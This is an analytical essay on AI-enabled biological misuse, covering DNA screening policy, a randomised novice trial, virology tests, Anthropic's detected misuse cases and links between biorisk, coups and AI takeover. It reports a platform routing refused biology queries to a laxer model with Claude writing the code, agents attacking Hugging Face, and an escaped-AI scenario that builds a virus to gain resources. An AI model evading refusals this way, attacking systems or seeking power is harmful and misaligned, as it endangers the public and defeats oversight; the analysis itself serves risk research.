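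Two kinds of AI could help an attacker. General language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain, plan and troubleshoot in ordinary language. Biological design tools are trained on data such as genetic sequences and protein structures, and can predict a protein's shape, propose new proteins or estimate the effect of a mutation. Before 2020, finding the structure of one protein could take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has since predicted over 200 million structures.

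A general model could make the most difference for a novice, because a novice has so much to learn. Most attempts would probably still fail or cause a small local outbreak. A pandemic is much less likely but possible, because a disease that spreads well can keep spreading without a skilled attacker. Design tools offer a novice little on their own. Transformer's reporter, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a protein in AlphaFold's database and struggled to make sense of the results.

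That difficulty may not last. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience expects that biologists will soon ask their questions to AI agents, which will run the specialised AI tools and explain the results in plain language. A novice could then use those tools without understanding them. The novice would still have to make whatever the tools proposed, and a design that looks good on a computer may not work in a living organism.

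Trained scientists start much closer to success than people without training. A general model could save them time and cover the parts of the work outside their specialty, so they would need fewer colleagues who might notice something and report it. A successful attack by one of them could plausibly do as much harm as a natural pandemic. Design tools might let them make a pathogen worse than natural ones. But someone would have to test the changes in repeated laboratory experiments, and each experiment adds to the risk of an accident or of getting caught.

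States already have scientists and laboratories, so general models would mainly make their weapons programmes faster, smaller and easier to hide. Design tools could matter more to states than to anyone else, because a state can test many designs. The worst result would be a pandemic deadlier than any natural one, caused by deliberate release or by accident. The Soviet Union ran a very large secret programme after signing the treaty that banned biological weapons, so a treaty alone does not prevent such programmes. States have a strong reason for restraint, because a contagious weapon could spread to their own people. Amodei thinks that even dictatorships want to prevent large bioterrorist attacks, and that this could be one of the few areas where rivals agree to limits on AI.

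The most extreme possibility is mirror life. Its molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary organisms, so existing organisms might be unable to break it down. In the worst case it could destroy all life on Earth. A group of scientists warned in 2024 that someone could plausibly create mirror bacteria within one to a few decades. Amodei thinks that only an AI far more capable than current models could make this happen much sooner. Mirror life is therefore not a current risk on present evidence, but it means the worst outcome of biological misuse could be far more severe than a pandemic.

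Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reports no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own. The immediate concern is that an AI system could make the work easier, cheaper and less lonely for a person.

### Screening DNA orders

An AI system's advice has no physical effect until someone uses it to make something. Biologists often order custom DNA from synthesis companies, which can refuse orders. Before shipping, a company compares the order with databases of dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is. If either check raises concerns, the company asks about the intended use and decides whether to fill the order.

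Many companies screen orders voluntarily. Gammack, who wrote *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, heads one of them. Screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning away a customer, who can then go to a less careful company. Voluntary screening evidently left a very large gap. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of a historical pandemic virus.

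On June 3, 2026, AI executives, scientists and security experts published an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory. The signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. They warn that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons may "meaningfully erode" as AI improves. They also ask for records of what companies sell and to whom, so that investigators can trace a suspicious sequence, according to Mint's *AI is making bioweapons easier to design*.

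The AI companies had an obvious reason to support this measure, since others would bear most of the cost. But the DNA makers Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies signed too. Companies that already screen would benefit from a law that required their competitors to screen too, though this self-interest does not make the proposal worse.

National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) describes S. 3741, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require companies to screen both orders and customers.

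The White House acted first, issuing a national screening policy on November 5, 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the policy in detail. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

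The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. New machines must not run any job that an approved screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

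A 2024 federal framework had already tied research funding to the choice of supplier (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*), but it largely let suppliers vouch for themselves. Under the new policy, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test them. In 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of a report in *Science*, the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy calls the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress. He also warns that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money for it.

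### What screening can miss

The policy does not apply to people who receive no federal money. A lone attacker is unlikely to have a research grant, so the policy helps against one only if suppliers choose to screen everyone. Some probably will, because running two systems is awkward. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to. NTI wants Congress to require screening by every company that sells to the American market.

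Foreign suppliers are another gap in screening. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* estimates that China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers and proposes that the two governments discuss screening. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign companies would adopt screening to keep access to American customers. The rules would reach larger exporters first and might never reach small suppliers that sell only at home.

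Screening may also fail to recognise a dangerous order. Most systems look for resemblance to known pathogens and toxins, but AI design tools can produce an unfamiliar-looking sequence that keeps a harmful function. To catch it, suppliers would have to judge what the sequence does, which is much harder. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, noted that a federal standard of this kind was due to begin on October 13, although the government had not issued the promised guidance. NIST is now responsible for maintaining both the list of worrying sequences and the method for identifying them.

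Esvelt welcomes the new policy but thinks a determined buyer could exploit the 50-nucleotide minimum and the number of separate suppliers. Monrad and colleagues agree that screening only longer sequences is not enough now that assembly techniques have improved. They are working on checks for shorter sequences. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins adds that many synthesisers already in laboratories fall outside the policy, and that some routes to a dangerous pathogen do not involve ordering DNA.

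A supplier that screens orders well can stop careless and inexperienced buyers, the people AI might help most. Screening is much less effective against a skilled scientist and hardly affects a state with its own equipment.

### Why open-weight models matter

Anthropic runs a separate classifier that blocks biological weapons content in its closed models' answers. For some models, the classifier costs close to 5% of what it costs to run the model. Users of an open-weight model can run it without such a filter, and the developer cannot see what they ask.

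Safeguards on closed models therefore give society time to strengthen its other defences. If an open-weight model reaches a dangerous level of ability nine months after the first closed one, society has nine months. After that, no AI company can refuse an attacker's requests, so screening and ordinary policing have to stop the attacker. ChinaTalk considers this a particular problem in China, where more of the leading models are open and developers have done less to stop their models from giving dangerous answers about biology.

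Most biological design tools are also open, and many have no safeguards. Restricting them would hinder useful research more than restricting a chatbot's answers about weapons would, because researchers use the same tools to develop medicines and vaccines. This strengthens the case for controlling physical materials, which can be done without affecting most research.

### Detecting and containing an outbreak

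Early detection can still greatly reduce the harm if an attack succeeds. If cases double every week and the authorities respond as soon as they notice, noticing four weeks earlier means responding to one-sixteenth as many cases. Monitoring can find an outbreak before doctors recognise it, and protective equipment and cleaner indoor air can slow its spread before anyone identifies the pathogen.

Vaccines take longer because, although developers can design an mRNA vaccine for a new virus quickly, they still have to test, manufacture and distribute it. Amodei expects such defences to help only to a limited extent for now, because a pathogen spreads by itself while a response requires millions of people to organise, so he puts prevention first. Gronvall would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparation. These would also help against natural pandemics, so they are worth having even if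 AI never helps anyone make a biological weapon.

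## What trials, tests and detected cases show about biological misuse

Amodei's argument depends on AI giving malicious novices skills they would otherwise lack. Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested something close to this in the summer of 2025 and found little effect, even though AI models already beat most virologists on written tests. Since then, Anthropic has described how some working scientists used its models for research on dangerous viruses and toxins.

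### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 153 people with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory techniques. One group of 77 could use the internet and the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' filters for dangerous content switched off. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI. All participants first received four hours of training in using AI.

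For eight weeks, participants came to the laboratory for four hours a day and worked alone on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, chose their materials from a list that included useless items, and could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each one came from.

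The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus). Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, but with so few successes, the 95% interval is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances by about three-quarters or more than doubling them.

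The other results slightly favour AI. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group. That difference was just short of statistically significant overall, but it was significant among people who attended regularly. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group did better on 21 of them. AI seems to have helped people start the work and get further through it, but not to complete all of it.

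Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results for all the tasks in one statistical model, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), and found an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all.

Bad advice was one reason AI didn't help more. Hong and colleagues analysed participants' conversations with the models and found that the models gave usable instructions for routine procedures, but often got DNA sequences wrong and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI made their first requests for materials sooner than people without it, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked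 plausible but were wrong".

Between the second week and the eighth, participants in the AI group came to see the AI as less helpful, while those without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any AI model.

### Reading the 1.4 estimate

A small benefit at each step can compound into a large one. If a project has five independent steps and a novice has a 50% chance at each, the chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If AI multiplies the chance at each step by 1.4, to 70%, the overall chance rises to 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The trial is compatible with that increase, but also with a multiplier of 0.74, the bottom of the interval, which would lower the chance at each step to 37% and the overall chance to less than 1%.

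The example probably exaggerates how much the gains multiply. Three independent gains of 1.42 would combine to about 2.9, but the estimated gain from the same statistical model for the three core tasks together was only 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35). One likely reason is that the people who finish all the tasks are mostly those who already do well at each step, so AI has less room to improve their chances.

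The trial was also too small to reliably detect the effect it was designed to measure. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) in a companion survey expected 12% without AI and 27% with it. The tasks turned out to be much harder than any of them expected. At the actual success rates, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, and a 73% chance if it tripled them.

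So the trial can't show that AI made no difference, but it does show that far fewer than 40% of novices could finish with help from mid-2025 AI. One of the trial's senior authors, writing for METR (2026), says the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat.

A real attempt would be harder than the trial in some ways and easier in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain or hide anything, and worked on separate, partly simplified tasks that fall far short of making a weapon. But they could not study at home and had only eight weeks, while an attacker might take years and get much better at using AI. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work for a model to examine, which a more practised user would probably have done. However, the participants who used AI most were not significantly more successful at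 growing cells, so heavier use alone may not help much.

Luca Righetti, another senior author, told Hindustan Times that people should not dismiss the fact that any novices produced a virus. That is a fair point about novices, but five of the nine who completed the core tasks had no AI, so their success is more a sign of what novices can do with the internet and a well-stocked laboratory than of what AI adds.

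The trial's largest limitation is the age of the models it tested. Four leading models with better biological abilities came out in the six months Active Site took to publish, and Torres thinks these are less likely to invent plausible but wrong sequences. Until results with current models appear, the trial is good evidence about the summer of 2025 but fairly weak evidence about today. Active Site planned to report a follow-up trial in late 2026.

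### Written tests

SecureBio developed the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. The questions cover practical knowledge that is hard to find in a textbook. According to Hindustan Times, three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the parts they took. Novices using AI scored 28%, and recent models working alone scored between 55% and 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists.

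The test leaves out openly hazardous material, so a good score shows general skill in virology. Developers also don't always use the same version of the test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) places a new model, Beam, among the best performers. The report counts 279 questions in the full test but excludes the 172 that require images, which leaves 107. Results on those may be weak evidence of whether a model can interpret a photograph of a failed experiment, the kind of help a novice in a laboratory might need most.

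The 28% comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study by Scale AI, an American company, and SecureBio. ("Dual-use" means useful for both good and harmful purposes.) Novices tried to solve several sets of biology problems on a computer. Some novices had AI, and others had only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. On three of the four tests where the comparison was possible, they also beat experts who had only the internet.

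The blog post *Novice Uplift?* points out that the 4.16 multiple starts from a very low base, with accuracy rising from about 5% to 17%. (Those figures give a ratio of about 3.4, so the 4.16 presumably includes a statistical adjustment.) Novices using AI still got most answers wrong. But the result is much harder to explain by chance than the Active Site result, and it shows that AI can greatly improve novices' answers to written questions.

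Almost 90% of participants in the study said they had little difficulty getting dual-use information out of the models. The developers' safeguards at the time evidently did not stop ordinary people from getting answers about biology, although the participants were solving test problems, not seeking a weapon.

Models also write procedures well. In December 2025, AISI reported that major models could reliably produce laboratory protocols for building viruses and bacteria, according to Hindustan Times. In the same month, two RAND scientists showed that commercial models could help with the hardest stage of recreating a known virus. Both findings make it hard to argue that models lack the relevant information, but they do not show whether a novice could carry out the procedure, which is what the trial tested.

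### Why test scores and laboratory results differ

The Virology Capabilities Test gives a model problems that are already well described in specialist language. A novice with a failed experiment has to work out which details matter and describe them, and may leave out the detail that would explain the failure.

The novice then has to judge the model's answer. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who recorded the memories of former Cold War weapons programme workers, notes that users who need a model's help can't tell when its advice is bad. Suppose a procedure involves five decisions and a model is right about each 60% of the time. A novice who always follows the model gets all five right about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). A scientist who catches and corrects half of the model's errors gets each decision right 80% of the time and all five right about 33% of the time (0.8⁵), roughly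 four times as often as the novice.

A novice who can start again and learn from each failure could eventually finish despite a lot of bad advice, if their materials and patience lasted. The results of an eight-week trial may therefore not apply to someone with several years.

Users can also make a good model's answers worse. In the Scale AI study, models working alone often did better than novices using them. One participant commented, "Models disagreed here, so I tried to pick the right one." This problem may shrink even if users learn no more biology, because an agent that does a whole task by itself leaves them fewer choices to get wrong.

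Tacit knowledge is also part of the difference. The popularity of YouTube in the trial supports this, since a video can show how a healthy culture looks or how to hold a tool. But more than half of the participants without AI managed the cell-growing task, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be harder because it depends on tacit knowledge. The models' errors did the most harm in DNA assembly, which required more correct choices of sequences and materials.

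Machines could do some of the manual laboratory work. In testimony to the US Congress, Pannu (2025) describes two tests of AI in biology. On one, which covered tasks such as controlling laboratory robots, the best models beat most human experts, and their code ran in a real laboratory. The other measured whether agents could analyse biological data by themselves, and the agents were still far from replacing a human colleague. An attacker would need access to an automated laboratory, so for now automation mostly helps people who already have that access.

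### Help for trained scientists

Torres thinks the trial should reduce concern about people with no scientific background. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience thinks people with advanced biology degrees may gain more, and the example of the five decisions illustrates why they might.

Public evidence on how much AI helps experts is thin and mostly comes from Anthropic. According to Hindustan Times, the company found that PhD-level scientists using its Mythos and Opus models worked much faster and wrote better protocols for complex virology experiments than those with only the internet. But every protocol contained errors that would have made it fail in practice. In another exercise, experts used Mythos to plan a catastrophic biological agent, and evaluators found flaws in even the best plans.

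Anthropic's evaluators also reported that when an expert suggested an unworkable idea, the models often developed it enthusiastically instead of recommending another approach. This fault could waste months of a scientist's time, but it is an unreliable protection against misuse because developers are trying to correct it for their legitimate customers.

None of these exercises tested whether the plans worked in a laboratory. Even if an expert evaluator finds a critical error in a written plan, a skilled team might find and fix it during the lab work. A trial with such teams would be much harder to run than the Active Site trial with novices, which cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year. METR notes that experts are difficult to recruit, that success is harder to define when the work is new, and that the research needs closer supervision.

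Trials with volunteers are poorly suited to measuring how much AI could speed up a state's weapons programme. The best public information comes from the cases Anthropic disclosed.

### AI-designed viruses

Biological design tools could propose new organisms, while general-purpose AI models mostly help with organisms that scientists already know. In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported using AI to design complete virus genomes. Of roughly 300 designs, 16 produced working viruses. These viruses infect only bacteria, and the researchers had excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from the training data.

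That experiment showed that AI can design a whole virus. The conditions were favourable, because the virus was very small and well studied, and skilled scientists could test hundreds of attempts in a harmless host. The ability to spread between people is much more complicated than the ability to infect bacteria in a dish, and a computer can't confirm that a design has it. Hindustan Times noted in spring 2026 that no published experiment had shown whether AI could help people make viruses or bacteria that cause disease.

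A study funded by the US Department of War concluded that AI design tools could one day make pathogens spread more easily, cause worse disease or resist treatment. The Belfer Center at Harvard considers AI-assisted pathogen design the path to misuse with the worst potential long-term consequences. It thinks physical obstacles, such as the need for laboratories and trained staff, still matter but are getting weaker. These are reasonable expert judgements about what could happen, but they are not evidence that anyone can design such pathogens now.

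Better evidence will be hard to get legally. In 2025 a Microsoft team designed 76,000 altered DNA sequences based on dangerous agents to test whether DNA suppliers' screening would catch them. After being warned that others might interpret making the sequences as developing biological weapons, the team did not make any to test whether they worked. The study therefore revealed a weakness in screening but did not show how many of the designs were dangerous. Building real weapon components to measure how much AI helps would probably violate the international treaty against such weapons, so some of the most important quantities may stay unknown to the public.

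### The cases Anthropic found

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described five cases in which researchers used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic believes it is the first company to publish such evidence. All the users had disguised their location or identity to get access. Anthropic withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries.

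| Research | Who asked | What Claude did | What Anthropic's filter did |
|---|---|---|---|
| How chikungunya virus might spread better or evade immunity | Scientists planning work at a military institute, through a platform with dozens of users | Later helped edit research documents | Blocked the original grant application |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | A researcher at a credible institution | Helped plan studies, analyse data and edit text | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
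| How poxviruses evade the immune system | A customer of a reseller | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour | Let it through |
| Venom toxins, with the stated aim of finding new medicines | A state-supported researcher | Helped build a catalogue and a design program | Mostly let it through |
| Redesigned toxins | A researcher in a national programme | Helped with the research and progress reports | Mostly let it through |

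Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but its filter stopped only the first request outright, and in the last three cases the work went ahead largely undisturbed until the bans. Anthropic says that this is how the filter should behave, because its purpose is to keep novices away from known weapons of catastrophic power, and those three cases involved scientists doing research with plausible medical uses. Headlines gave a somewhat different impression. The New York Times ran the headline *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, and Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, writes that the company blocked five concerning chats.

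The bans did not last either, and the operator of the first platform was back within days. It also built a system that sent biology questions to a competitor's less strict model whenever Claude was likely to refuse. Claude wrote much of the code for this system, which the operator presented as a fix for excessive refusals. A developer's safeguards are therefore only as effective as those of the least careful developer whose models can do the same work. Gounder similarly objects that Anthropic acted voluntarily and that no law requires other companies to do the same.

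#### What is known of intent

Anthropic does not claim that any of the five meant harm. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* reports that Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told The New York Times that it was not seeing anyone announce a plan to kill everybody "in a comic book kind of way". Research on how a virus evades the immune system can lead to a vaccine or to a worse virus, and even the scientists may not know which their employer wants. Most of the thousands of people who worked in the Soviet Union's secret Biopreparat programme thought they were doing basic or defensive research.

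Experts disagree about the cases. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before publication, called them "chilling examples". According to Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*, Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, told *Science* that many, perhaps all, of the experiments were basic research. Scientists often study mutations that have already appeared in nature, which does not mean they are designing a more dangerous virus. Andersen also worries about companies deciding on their own which research is too dangerous to continue.

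Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, thinks the published facts aren't enough to tell whether any of the work was connected to a weapons programme. He would want to see the researchers' publications, their funding, their institutions' connections and other evidence that the country had such a programme. Wain-Hobson, who writes regularly for the campaign group Biosafety Now, thinks this is too generous and asks why conscientious scientists doing basic research would hide who they are.

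A disguised location is weak evidence of bad intent, because Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in the countries concerned and a scientist there has to disguise their location to use it for anything, including cancer research. When Anthropic examined 30 days of use by institutions linked to adversary states, it found about 35 research efforts, and most were ordinary civilian science. It is more troubling that the chikungunya work was meant for a military institute, and that the researcher in the fifth case told Claude to keep the names of the toxins and viral proteins vague in official progress reports. Koblentz is probably right that even these facts don't establish a weapons programme, but they are good reasons for a government to investigate further.

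Some requests are openly malicious. According to Wain-Hobson, Google told the BBC that someone had tried to get step-by-step instructions for making biological weapons from its Gemini model. Anthropic suspects that people who state such a purpose are usually not very sophisticated. Filters are best at stopping these people, and the Active Site trial suggests they would have been unlikely to succeed even with the instructions.

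#### What they could have done without AI

Marc Eloit, a virologist retired from the Institut Pasteur, thinks that scientists could have achieved everything he has seen in the five cases without using AI. The details mostly support him. These were working researchers, and at least some seem to have had access to suitable laboratories and live viruses. In the bird flu case, Anthropic estimates that Claude's help was mainly clerical. An AI system that writes a grant application in an hour saves an expert days or weeks of work, but it is work the expert could already do.

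Saving time is still a form of uplift. The application in the poxvirus case included the central hypothesis, the design of the experiments and plans for what to do if they failed, which is closer to scientific work than clerical work. Eloit adds that AI lets more people use such methods and could discover new ways of making a pathogen more dangerous. The bioengineer Drew Endy does not think chatbots such as Claude have transformed the threat, but he thinks models specialised in biology might.

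Anthropic chose the five cases because they were notable, so they are not a representative sample. It saw only what people did with its own models, and outsiders can't check its account while the names are secret. It also concluded that companies should offer their strongest biology tools only to verified users, a system it was already moving towards. The cases are still fairly good evidence that scientists working on dangerous pathogens in countries without official access want American AI enough to go to some trouble to get it. Anthropic says the cases are not evidence of an imminent threat.

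### Developers' thresholds and "cannot rule out"

Developers can't wait for an eight-week trial of every new model, so they use capability thresholds to decide on safeguards. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and Anthropic treats its strongest models as having reached it. The higher one, CB-2, covers help with novel weapons that could be far more destructive.

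In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. It also wrote that the model without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Both can be true because a model could save a skilled team a great deal of work without being able to take it all the way to a novel weapon. But the help a model could give below the threshold ranges widely, and a reader who sees only "not crossed" would be too reassured.

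OpenAI's nearest equivalent to CB-1 is a "High" rating in biology, which also concerns helping novices make known threats. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons.

When developers say they "cannot rule out" that a model is dangerous, they mean they lack enough evidence that it is safe. While models scored below experts on written tests, a developer could reasonably say that they were not good enough to be dangerous. Once models scored above experts, developers could no longer make that argument, but the scores did not show that anybody could make a weapon with them. The Active Site trial used models with very high scores and found no clear benefit on its main measure.

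Written tests are better at ruling out dangerous help than at confirming it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that before testing there is a 20% chance that a model would give novices dangerous help. Suppose also that every dangerous model would beat the experts on a written test, and so would 70% of harmless ones. If the model does worse than the experts, the chance that it is dangerous falls to zero. If it beats them, the chance rises only to about 26% (0.2 ÷ 0.76).

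In September Anthropic said tests had clearly shown that its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4, were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It can't say the same of its current models, so it has put stronger restrictions on a wide range of biology questions, most notably for Fable 5. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) quotes the lead author of a RAND report, who said in August that AI's biological abilities were advancing very fast but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

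When a developer treats a threshold as crossed without being sure, its model refuses questions from legitimate scientists. But safeguards take months to build and improve. A developer that waited for a laboratory trial to prove the danger would have to build them while the dangerous model was in use, or withdraw the model until they were ready.

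## How the three risks affect one another

A developer that restricts a model because it might help someone make a biological weapon also decides who gets full access. This keeps the model from terrorists but gives more power to the people who still have access. Many proposed remedies have similar side effects, and each catastrophe could help cause another.

### How one catastrophe could cause another

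The soldiers, officials and engineers whom AI would replace in a coup are also the people most likely to notice a misaligned system and switch it off. After the coup, almost no one but the new ruler would be checking the AI, and he would depend on it for most of his information. His coup could therefore turn into an AI takeover, immediately or years later.

A biological attack could help someone stage a coup. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, points to the stay-at-home orders of the COVID-19 pandemic as evidence that governments can take radical steps in an emergency. After an attack, a president would have a good reason to ban gatherings, and could use the ban to stop protests or postpone an election. The president would still need people or machines to enforce the ban once the courts objected.

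Barak also sketches a longer chain of events. Job losses turn the public against AI, and then terrorists use it in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic. The American government panics and withdraws all new models from general use, so the best ones run only inside AI companies and national security agencies. China stops publishing its models and starts a secret programme of its own. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary lead and strikes first. In this story, the reaction to the attack does far more damage than the attack itself. The outline is rough, but Barak thinks a combination of problems is the most likely reason the transition would go badly.

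An AI system might also use a disease to gain power. Barak recounts a scenario by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in which an escaped AI creates a virus so that people desperate for a cure will give it computers and laboratories. He finds this scenario less realistic than *AI 2027* because it relies more on a sudden jump in the AI's ability.

### Whether a coup would replace a takeover

If one person seized control first, AI systems might have less opportunity to do so. When Davidson presented *AI-Enabled Coups* online, he argued that the problem of coups deserved work even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, because so few people were working on it. A commenter drew nearly the opposite conclusion, assuming that an AI takeover would destroy all the value of the future and a human dictatorship a tenth of it. On that assumption, a coup that prevented an AI takeover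 by ending the race to build AI would be the lesser evil for anyone who put the chance of such a takeover above 10%.

Another participant answered that the coup attempt would itself make an AI takeover easy. The plotter has to rely on the AI to seize power, and he can't use many people to check it because most people oppose him. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the AI systems are misaligned and would take over, which would lose all of the future's value, and that a successful coup would lose 10% of it. If the coup prevented an AI takeover, the expected loss would fall from 20% to 10%. But if misaligned systems kept the power they had seized for the plotter, the expected loss would rise to 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 10%, or 28%.

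The second argument is more convincing. An AI that seizes a country and then hands it over as instructed was probably obedient from the start, and might never have attempted a takeover of its own. Even this is uncertain, because misaligned systems might keep the new ruler in office as long as a human figurehead was useful in dealing with other countries. Competition between countries would also continue unless the ruler's lead was large enough to end it. The figure of a tenth is open to doubt as well, since Davidson has argued that one person ruling the world might be even worse than an AI takeover.

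### Restricting AI or distributing it

Barak describes a conflict between controlling access to AI and distributing it widely. Biological misuse is the best reason for control, because a single user could start an epidemic. But the risk of a coup depends on how many independent groups have comparable AI, and restricting access reduces that number.

Barak would keep restrictions narrow and aim them at specific, measurable risks. This resolves much of the conflict for biology, since a filter can block questions about dangerous viruses while a journalist uses the same model to search government records. Narrow restrictions also allow the wide release of political strategy abilities that Davidson and colleagues recommend. It is less clear whether to restrict hacking abilities, because Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers eventually but thinks attackers may adopt it sooner.

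Developers cannot enforce even a narrow filter on open-weight models. These models spread power, since nobody can recall them, and outsiders can examine them for hidden loyalties. But a campaign group with an open model and one server would have far less power than a company running a million copies. Barak warns that unequal access to computing power, which open weights do not fix, could become unequal political power.

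For closed models, Barak prefers wide release combined with monitoring. A North Korean intelligence officer has little reason not to try an American model if he risks only a refusal, but he has much more to lose if the attempt might expose his whole plan. But monitoring means reading people's conversations, and a government could use the same system to find its opponents. Barak proposes letting only AI monitors see the data, under strict rules about what they can report. Anyone who could secretly change those rules would have a powerful surveillance system, so outsiders would also need to check the rules.

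### What a race does to each risk

Several companies at the same level could keep one another in check. But as Cotra points out on Planned Obsolescence, a tighter race leaves each of them less slack for work on alignment and control. Having more companies also means more chances for one of them to make a terrible mistake. If each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one does so rises from 10% with one company to about 41% with five.

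In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) examine three risks of a race between the United States and China: that a rival wins, that the race leads to war, and that humanity loses control of AI. They argue that racing would leave less time and money for safety research, encourage secrecy, and make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety. Officials who fear defeat above all else might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI.

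The paper has much less on coups and biological misuse. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home, and they mention new biological weapons mainly as one way AI might favour attackers. A race probably increases the risk of a coup more than the paper suggests, because it encourages secrecy inside companies and gives leaders a reason to automate their armies. It could either raise or lower the risk of biological misuse, because rushed companies might release a model before its safeguards were ready, while governments that treated AI as a military secret would keep it from terrorists.

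Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race because a country with a healthy lead can use some of that lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes both that China would not attack first and that the American government would use its lead for safety. They see little public sign that China is racing to superintelligence, though American talk of a race might persuade it to start. Public behaviour is weak evidence about secret programmes, but it is a good reason not to assume that the race has begun.

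### Slowing everyone down

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea, according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026).

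The signatories want these tools because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma. A company that slows down by itself loses customers while its rivals carry on, so companies may keep racing even if they would all prefer a slower pace.

Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He had two reasons. AI was speeding up the development of AI, and a group of agents as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps:

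1. Every leading company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to that of its own employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
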